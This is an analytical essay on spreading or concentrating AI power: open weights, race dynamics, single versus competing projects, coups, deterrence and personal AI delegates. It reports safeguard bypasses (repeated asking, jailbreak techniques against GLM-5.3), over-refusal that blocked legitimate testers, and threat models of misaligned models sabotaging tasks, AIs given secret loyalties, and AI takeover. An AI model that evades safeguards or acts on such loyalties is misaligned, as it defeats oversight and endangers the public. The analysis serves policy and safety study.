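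The best example of open weights helping defenders came in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted an AI to analyse the attack, but closed models' security filters blocked its questions, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead. GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models, but it was more useful here because it would answer. A defender who runs a model privately also doesn't have to send sensitive data to the model's developer. In this case, those developers would have included OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack.

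How far a trailing model can help depends on the job. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming security flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
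| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The open model found flaws as well as the model it was compared with, and finding flaws is the skill defenders need most. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair software before a stronger AI attacks it. But the open model was much worse at building attacks, and extra time didn't close the gap. Defenders also build attacks, to learn which flaws are urgent, so a leading AI might exploit a flaw that they had found and judged harmless.

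Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Operators of PHP servers were also unable to adapt that quickly.

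Open models give customers an alternative, which limits what a leading company can charge and demand. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 offered developers abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the price. Lambert argues that the long-term benefit, AI as a cheap commodity, is still far off because chips are so scarce. Companies that run open models for customers face little pressure to cut their margins, and he expects closed laboratories with larger and better-integrated data centres to win under these conditions. Competition also might not restrain a company that was about to seize power, or whose AI was, because the company might no longer care about losing sales.

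### Misuse, stray copies and haste

The most common objection to open release is that criminals can use the models too. AISI said its work was "largely unimpeded by safeguards" in the hacking tests it described in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

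SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Refusals like these help keep criminals out, but they also hindered SaferAI's legitimate testing and had earlier hindered Hugging Face, which was a victim.

In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it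 feared what attackers would do with such a model, but a few months later attackers could download one nearly as good.

Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI, AISI and SaferAI have no such interest and also found strong hacking skills or weak safeguards in Z.ai's models. How much damage follows is harder to judge. Blanco notes that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert, who builds open models and opposes a ban, wrote in November that there had been no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model, but that one was "a matter of when, not if". The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic fears, but such attacks are hard to trace because someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer.

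Closed models aren't secure either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an essay included in Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), Florian Brand argues that failures of closed models' safeguards cause real harm, while the special risks of open models remain hypothetical. These failures narrow the difference between open and closed models today but don't remove it, because xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they know about it.

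The number of people with access matters more as models become more dangerous. Suppose a model could cause a global catastrophe and, to use an invented figure, each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year. With ten people, the yearly risk is 0.01%. With 10,000 it is about 10%, and with a million a catastrophe is almost certain. Bostrom made this argument about engineered organisms. Where defenders can stop most attempts, giving more people access adds far less risk, and some of those people will be defenders.

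Misaligned copies are a separate problem because they can cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose a developer discovers, six months after release, that its model sabotages certain tasks. A closed developer can retire the model that day, but an open developer can only publish a correction, and people who don't hear about it or who prefer the old version will go on using it. Other companies may also have trained new models on the flawed model's answers. Outsiders are more likely to discover such a flaw if they have the weights, so releasing them can speed up its discovery but also delay its removal.

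For now, open models lag behind the leading systems. This makes them a weak check on the leader, but it also limits the danger from a misaligned open model, which would face stronger systems elsewhere. The danger grows once an open model is capable enough to do lasting damage even if someone else has a better one.

Haste was the drawback of openness that worried Bostrom most, but openness affects it differently when only the laboratories behind the leaders release their weights. A leading laboratory that paused for six months would lose its lead to a closed rival first, since the closed laboratories are only weeks apart. Open models would matter more if the closed laboratories agreed to pause together. Open developers four months behind could catch up before a six-month pause ended, though they might slow down without a leader to imitate. They therefore limit how long the closed laboratories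 can wait without losing their lead. Most of that pressure would remain if Moonshot kept its weights private, because Moonshot would still be close behind. Publishing the weights adds competitors that couldn't have started from scratch.

### The dispute over policy

In July 2026, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the Linux Foundation, published an open letter urging the US government not to crack down on open weights. Constantin (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the most prominent companies missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. The signatories have interests too. Lambert explains that Nvidia supports open models partly to avoid depending on a few huge customers who might design their own chips. Jensen Huang, who promoted the letter as head of Nvidia, has since resigned, and Lambert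 expects much of the company's funding for open models to disappear.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes the best argument on the letter's side, and it doesn't depend on anyone's business interests. She told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Thinking Machines makes the related point that if only a few laboratories know how to train and run strong models, everyone else becomes less able to understand or govern them. Published weights help keep that expertise widespread even when the models aren't the best available.

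Dario Amodei favours more caution, and *Media Monitor* presents him and Huang as the two poles of the debate. The main argument for caution is that a release can't be undone. Anthropic can screen questions about hacking and biological weapons and shut down accounts, but nobody can do either for a downloaded model. If keeping a model closed proves to be a mistake, its developer can still release it later. This favours waiting, though less so if a few companies use the time to gain power they won't give up. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

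Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to compete with Chinese open models instead of banning its own. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave them in circulation. He proposes that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also thinks the two countries could agree on mutual rules more easily if both had strong open models to regulate. Even if a safer American model attracted businesses and researchers, a criminal could still choose a Chinese one with weaker safeguards, so the plan needs the agreement with China more than Hedlin suggests.

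Neither government had settled its policy by the autumn. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary testing framework covered some closed models but no open ones. China's rules focus on political content and social stability. In July, Shen (2026) reported analysts' warnings that Chinese policy might soon shift, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*. Open weights are a fragile safeguard against concentrated power because they depend so much on one government's policy. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing, people everywhere would keep the models they had, but the supply of new ones near the frontier would mostly end.

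### Publishing later and training on less

Some developers now look for ways to publish weights with less risk, such as delaying their release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot likewise offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only on its own service at first, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

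Thinking Machines describes releasing a model in stages. A developer first gives a few defenders access through its own servers, then opens a monitored service to the public, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before that last step, it can let people retrain the model on its servers, which gives them many of the benefits of open weights while the developer can still watch for misuse and revoke access. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also recommends stricter conditions for stronger models, and suggests that some weights might go only to verified users. The LLaMA leak suggests that such a restriction may not last long.

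Two weeks is enough time to find flaws, but the PHP emergency suggests that it isn't enough for every organisation to install the fixes. Defenders got a much longer head start when Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview in April, more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The usual gap between closed and open models therefore gives defenders more time than the delays open developers have chosen so far. A longer delay would give them more time but leave people who rely on open models further behind. Another four months would roughly double the present lag.

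Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines retrained copies of it to comply with harmful requests and tested how dangerous they were. This check is sensible because it assumes that users will remove the safeguards. The copies were no more capable in the dangerous fields than open models that people could already download, so the company concluded that release would add little risk. That standard works for a model less capable than the best open models, but it offers less guidance for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. Once somebody publishes that model, every later one of equal strength passes the test. Thinking Machines admits that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

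Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. This tries to prevent the model from gaining a dangerous ability, whereas safeguards added after training hide one it still has. Thinking Machines believes filtering could work well in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols and laboratory results that a model can't easily reason out. It cites *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), as early evidence that filtering documents can lower a model's scores on dangerous tasks without harming unrelated skills.

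Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the possible gain. The remaining gain may have come partly from better general skill at programming and planning. Even after the removal, the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests.

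This was a limited trial of filtering. Maier explains that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly changed its later training, so the base probably kept whatever it had already learned about hacking. Filtering the base model's data as well might have achieved more. But a capable model might work out what its developers left out, and a user with the missing documents could train it on them. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent study that found no current method that withstands every attempt to undo a model's safeguards. Filtering also makes it harder for defenders to test their own systems, because they use the same skills. And it addresses only misuse, since a model with no knowledge of pathogens can still pursue aims that its developers never intended.

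### Open release and the four routes

Open weights provide modest help against takeover by one misaligned system. Defenders can use open models to repair software before an attack, and can keep using them if the leading laboratory cuts off access to its own. Researchers may also learn to recognise the misalignment by studying a similar open model. But open weights don't give defenders an AI as strong as the attacker, or the data centres to run enough copies of a weaker one. If the leading laboratory's advantage grows quickly, the help could become negligible just when people need it. Open release also puts pressure on careful laboratories to hurry, which could make a misaligned system more likely.

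Open release probably makes takeover by several misaligned systems more likely, at least once open models are strong enough to take part. It creates many copies that nobody can retire, encourages other developers to build on the same models, and makes it harder for laboratories to pause. It also allows outside research that helps reduce the risk, and this benefit could outweigh the harms if the research led to much better alignment methods. But laboratories could get much of that research by giving outsiders supervised access instead.

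The effect of open release on gradual disempowerment is harder to predict. A town or small business that runs its own model depends less on a distant company and can adapt the model to local needs. But cheap open models also lower the cost of replacing workers. And if a government required firms to keep people in charge of important decisions, it would find the rule harder to enforce on software that anyone can modify. The ten freight companies would have dropped their human checks just as readily with open models as with closed ones.

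Open weights are most clearly useful when a small group tries to seize power. Such a group gains a great deal if it alone has strong AI and can keep it from journalists, courts, opposition parties and other countries. Open weights prevent the group from fully cutting them off. But the plotters could also use an open model, with no safeguards and no developer watching, so open release does more against a company or government that already dominates AI than against a faction that has no AI of its own. It helps less against a government that controls the country's data centres, because most citizens could then run only models small enough for a home computer.

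## Many competing laboratories or one joint project

Even if no laboratory published its models' weights, several could still compete to build the most capable AI, as they do now. Some people want to preserve this competition. Others want governments to merge the laboratories into one project, or close all but one, because they think competition makes developers careless.

Competition limits what any one owner can do, because customers can leave and rivals have the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Having several laboratories also gives humanity more than one chance to solve alignment. Competition can reward safety too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes "races to the top" in which developers examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer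 products because customers want them. Customer demand has this effect only if customers can tell which products are safer. But competition also pressures developers to hurry, which worried Bostrom.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this pressure to cut precautions as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

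Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by cutting precautions.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at

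s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = e = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. With five teams, each team wins one time in five on average, but a given cut in safety raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with two.

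Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

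In every column, the outcome is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would gain by undercutting it. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. This is a problem for the case for distribution, which needs followers close behind the leader, because in the model a close follower makes the leader take more risks.

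More teams don't always raise the risk. When skill matters a great deal (μ = 5, e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are rarely all weak. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every case, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects. They note that secrecy about capabilities, which the model's results otherwise support, can make trust harder to build.

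The model can't show that a single project would be safe. In the model, a lone team would choose complete safety and achieve it because it has no rivals, but a real project could be careless or wrong about whether its methods work. The model also leaves out the main benefits of distribution. Its race ends with the first AI, so a more careful rival can't repair the damage, and a winner that sets up a dictatorship counts as a success.

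### One bad laboratory or one good one

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether a careful rival could repair the damage. Davidson thought that if Buterin was right about defence, people should be much happier with a world in which just one laboratory solves alignment, and should oppose merging the laboratories. Kokotajlo answered Buterin that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, although weaker misaligned ones might be tolerable. On that view, an aligned AI that is only the second most powerful does little good, and Kokotajlo expected careful laboratories to fall behind. But he didn't want an unchecked monopoly either. He favoured international coordination that would be "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is.

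Readers had a similar argument in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay. One commenter compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, so more projects mean more draws. The commenter thought a single misaligned AI would be enough for catastrophe, because people die easily and give in to threats against their families. They also thought that having an aligned AI three months earlier wouldn't help much.

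One of the essay's authors replied that a single responsible laboratory might be enough to protect everyone, by sharing a method of alignment, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AIs seek power, or showing that careful development can be profitable. The commenter gave these a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk if they happened, but doubted that a company would give its competitors such a valuable alignment method. The author thought that good laboratories currently matter more than bad ones, but that this could reverse once AIs can design weapons able to end the world.

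The main disagreement is whether one aligned AI is enough to protect people or one misaligned AI is enough to cause disaster. The author eventually concluded that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### What a single project could gain

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all American chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But Forethought warns that China might pool its own chips in response, and that a government that justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it hard to pause.

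A single project might be easier to protect from thieves. The commenter who described the urn supposed that an attacker had a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects and a 33% chance at each, the attacker would have a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. But a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract stronger attacks sooner, and a government could provide or require good security at several companies. Forethought isn't sure which effect is larger.

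The most ambitious argument for a monopoly is that it could stop dangerous AI from spreading. If AI makes some weapon cheap and nobody can defend against it, somebody may have to prevent others from building models that can design it. Ten competing companies would have trouble agreeing to do this. In the extreme version that Amadori and colleagues describe, the first developer of superintelligence uses threats or force to stop every other AI programme. That would require a decisive strategic advantage, so a monopoly that could stop all dangerous AI from spreading could also disempower everyone outside it.

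### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AIs that obey only that person. Someone could give AIs a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards the interests of one person or group that would remain after other people started using them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AIs best at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

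A single project would make the last two easier. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty, and the project would have no competitors to force it to sell its best model. It would also work closely with one government under one president, while several companies would be more independent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AI progress accelerated enough.

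Rules could limit these dangers by, for example, requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk assessments, and avoid political lobbying and media investment. But Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project had enormous power. A monopoly follows its rules only as long as somebody can enforce them, and it lacks the competitors that force other companies to sell good products to survive.

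Competition doesn't rule out a coup either. One of several companies could build a secret loyalty into its AI, and the pressure of a race might give its chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal it. Forethought suggests preventing any company from getting too far ahead by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power also counts gains from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year, so at that rate rivals would be less than a year behind. The leading laboratories are already much closer together, so the rule would matter only if one of them pulled away.

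A human coup could also become an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep those AIs under control. If the AIs were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. A project that makes a coup easier therefore also makes it easier for one misaligned system to take over, unless the project has solved alignment first.

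Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends on its view that misalignment is less than 10% likely to cause catastrophe. To use invented numbers, a merger might lower the risk of AI takeover by a quarter and raise the risk of a human coup from 5% to 12%. For someone who puts the initial risk of takeover at 40%, the merger would cut that risk by ten percentage points, which outweighs the seven points of added coup risk. If they put it at 8%, the cut would be only two points, too small to offset the added coup risk. Forethought also doubts that a merger would lower the risk of takeover much, since it expects the race with China to intensify.

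### Several states in charge of one project

Several states could run a single project together, which would keep some of the benefits of centralisation with less danger of a coup. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher Will MacAskill weighs the arguments for such a project and drafts a treaty to create one. Forethought has also discussed a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment.

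The voting rules would determine how much authority the states share. Suppose the United States has 52% of the votes and ten partners have 4.8% each. If decisions need a simple majority, the United States can decide everything alone, and the partners are little more than investors. If decisions need two-thirds, it must persuade at least four partners, and any seven partners can block it.

Giving more states the power to block decisions makes deadlock more likely. This was the main objection to Kokotajlo's comparison with the Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, replied that the Council's five permanent members regularly use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies, as Russia has done over Ukraine. Deadlock may be the safest outcome when members are deciding whether to train a more powerful AI, since the AI doesn't get trained, but it could be fatal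 when they are deciding whether to shut down a misaligned AI that is already running. A treaty could therefore require wide agreement to start a training run but let any one member stop it.

Votes also matter less if one member has physical control. If every data centre is in the United States, an American president could seize the project and ignore its partners. Placing essential equipment in several countries would make this harder, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and parts of the chip supply chain across democracies.

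Countries could also pool their efforts without the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier AI together, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members would share authority within the partnership, but the partnership would add another developer to the race. It would also start far behind, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

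### Deterrence between states

States that can't agree to run a project together might still restrain each other by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that sees a rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance sabotages the rival's project. The state might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, but under MAIM a state attacks pre-emptively, to stop its rival from gaining an advantage.

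Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default relationship between AI powers, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. To keep MAIM stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and be open enough for rivals to recognise harmless projects. They would combine MAIM with nonproliferation, keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

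A state deciding whether to bid for dominance, like an AI deciding whether to attack, will be deterred only if the attempt is likely enough to fail. Rivals must detect the project, understand its purpose and sabotage it in time, so they need a high chance of success at each step. A project that depended more on better algorithms than on huge data centres would be harder to find and stop.

The main objection concerns the second step. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that people can disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas a missile launch is obvious. Suppose one project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies raise the alarm over 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. About two-thirds of the alarms would then be false. A state that bombed a data centre after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects and might start a war, but if it waited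 for certainty, it might act too late.

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* uses a similar threat to enforce a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Each could destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this lets states punish each other but gives them no procedure for deciding which AI work to allow. The *AI 2040* team replied in the comments that governments could settle disputes case by case, and that they would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. Such a procedure would also help deterrence, because a state is less likely to misread a project if it knows what both sides have permitted.

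Even if deterrence works, governments can still use AI to repress their own citizens, as Amodei warned. Deterrence also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since foreign powers have no reason to bomb a data centre whose AIs are replacing clerks.

### Developers and vetoes

The number of organisations building frontier AI is a separate question from the number of parties with a veto over them. A veto is the power to block a training run or a release, whether by law, treaty or sabotage.

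| Developers | Who can stop a project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only the person or group in charge of it | A national project under one leader |
| One | Several parties | An international project that needs wide agreement |
| Many | Only each project's own managers | Companies racing without regulation |
| Many | Several outside parties | Companies that need approval from more than one government |

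Suppose a certain kind of AI is too dangerous to build, and each decision-maker has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If ten developers each decide alone, there is an 89% chance that at least one builds it. If three authorities must all approve before anyone can build it, the chance is 0.8%, however many developers there are. These figures assume independent judgements, and authorities that relied on the same experts would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

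Vetoes also block useful work. If each authority has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe AI, the chance that at least one of the three rejects it is 49%. That rejection would be a serious loss if the AI would cure diseases or strengthen defences, though people can reconsider a rejection and may not be able to undo a disaster.

Part of the dispute over centralisation is about what the word means. The commenter who described the urn counted strict government control over who may train which models as centralisation. The essay's author used the word only for a world in which one project does all the pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model most of its abilities. He or she thought that the best versions of a world with several projects would also include strict control. The two could therefore support the same law but disagree about whether it was centralisation.

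Forethought suggests one arrangement for several developers and another for a single developer. Several projects could continue, but a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. Or a single project could do only pretraining and safety tests and share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Under the first arrangement, several developers could still check one another, and the central body could only refuse permission, which would give it less power than a body with its own superhuman AI. It could still abuse that power by approving only its allies' projects, and it would need inspectors and some means of enforcement.

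Kokotajlo's group now favors having many AI developers but few governments able to stop a project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. The American and Chinese governments would enforce the delay. A company in Brazil or India might then build frontier AI, but neither country's government would have comparable power to stop an American or Chinese project that endangered its people.

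## Personal AI delegates

Most people have no control over AI, whether it comes from one joint project or many competing laboratories. A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person and is meant to be loyal to them. Giving everyone a capable delegate would spread AI power much further than dividing it among ten companies, and Altman and Pachocki have a similar goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that delegates differ from earlier tools because people can hand whole tasks to many delegates at once, and because one person's delegates can compete directly with another's.

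### Three jobs

A delegate could protect its user from manipulation. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin wants loyal assistants to do this on people's own devices. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyser only slightly less intelligent. His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He thinks protection against scams is a natural market for testing such tools.

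Bargaining is a more ambitious job for delegates. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, so governments impose general rules instead. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects delegates to remove most of the cost of bargaining. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the delegate of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street, and each truck's agent either pays or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach a hospital, everyone's delegates drop their prices.

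Others are starting to build on this idea. Obadia (2026) describes a British research programme on agents that act as people's "faithful representatives". Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial in which delegates introduce event attendees to one another, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

Krier also wants delegates to represent people politically. The delegates would learn their users' values, debate policy with millions of other delegates and look for compromises, so that governments would hear from citizens continuously, not only at elections. Each person's delegate would have equal weight, whereas in economic bargaining the result would depend on what each side was willing to pay.

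### What a delegate can and can't win

A delegate could save its user a lot of time without preserving any of their power. To preserve human power, delegates must meet four conditions:

1. *Loyalty*: the delegate serves its user, and not its developer or an advertiser.
2. *Strength*: it is nearly as capable as the systems it faces.
3. *Independence*: no provider can alter it or switch it off against the user's wishes.
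4. *Something to bargain with*: the user has work, property, votes or rights that others need or have to respect.

Better technology could help with the first three conditions but not much with the fourth. Suppose that a person and a firm can together produce something worth 100. Each has a fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal, and whatever remains of the 100 is the surplus. If the person's fallback is a, the firm's is b, and the person's delegate wins a share w of the surplus, the person gets

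a + w(100 − a − b).

A person and a firm are bargaining over 100, and each has a fallback of 20. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 50. If AI can do the person's job, so that the person's fallback drops to 0 and the firm's rises to 60, an equal split of the surplus gives the person 20.

| Fallbacks (person, firm) | Delegate wins 30% of surplus | Delegate wins 50% | Delegate wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
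| 20, 20 | 38 | 50 | 80 |
| 0, 60 | 12 | 20 | 40 |

If a weak delegate wins 30% of the surplus instead of half, its user gets 38 instead of the original 50. But a stronger delegate can't make up for a bad bargaining position, because once the fallbacks have shifted, even winning the whole surplus would get the user only 40, less than the 50 an evenly matched delegate got before.

Delegates could improve some people's positions by helping them act together. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for accepting a factory's emissions. In the example above, if the firm can replace one worker but not all of them, bargaining together might cut the firm's fallback from 60 to 20, which would raise the workers' share from 20 to 40. If AI can replace all of them, bargaining together does not raise their share.

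The residents' outcome also depends on which rights each side starts with. Suppose extra emissions are worth 100 to the factory and do the residents 60 worth of harm. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent, and splitting the gain equally sets the price at 80, leaving the residents 20 better off. If the factory has a right to pollute, stopping it would cost the residents at least 100, which is more than the harm, so they accept the pollution and lose 60. In both cases the factory pollutes and the delegates are equally skilled, but the residents end up 80 worse off in the second.

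Krier recognises this problem and calls the starting rights a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. He also notes that a poor farmer might sell such a right cheaply because he needs cash now. To help poorer people, he suggests that governments or charities provide basic delegates, as they provide public defenders, or give everyone computing credits. This would ensure that people had delegates, but it wouldn't give them anything that others needed to buy.

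Rights are valuable only if somebody enforces them, and Krier relies on the state to do so. He acknowledges an objection, which he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that rulers can't credibly promise not to misuse their power later because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would make abuses harder to hide. That would help as long as exposure had consequences for rulers, but it might have none once a government no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes.

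Krier also accepts that delegates can do little about someone who intends to release a pathogen, because such a person isn't looking for a deal. The same is true of a misaligned AI that expects to win by force.

### Negotiations between unequal agents

The closest thing to a real test of unequal delegates is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

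For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's market lacked most of what might make such a gap dangerous. The participants were volunteers and colleagues, both sides used models from one company, and no business was trying to exploit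 anyone.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses with real retail prices. Compared with deals in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, giving the buyer a weaker model raised the average payment by 1% to 2%, and giving the seller a weaker one lowered it by 7% to 14%. Weak agents also broke their instructions. One small model exceeded its budget about 12% of the time, and some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. No real customers could step in during the simulation, and each buyer had only one seller, so buyers could not shop around. An AI also estimated the sellers' costs. The models are now old, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

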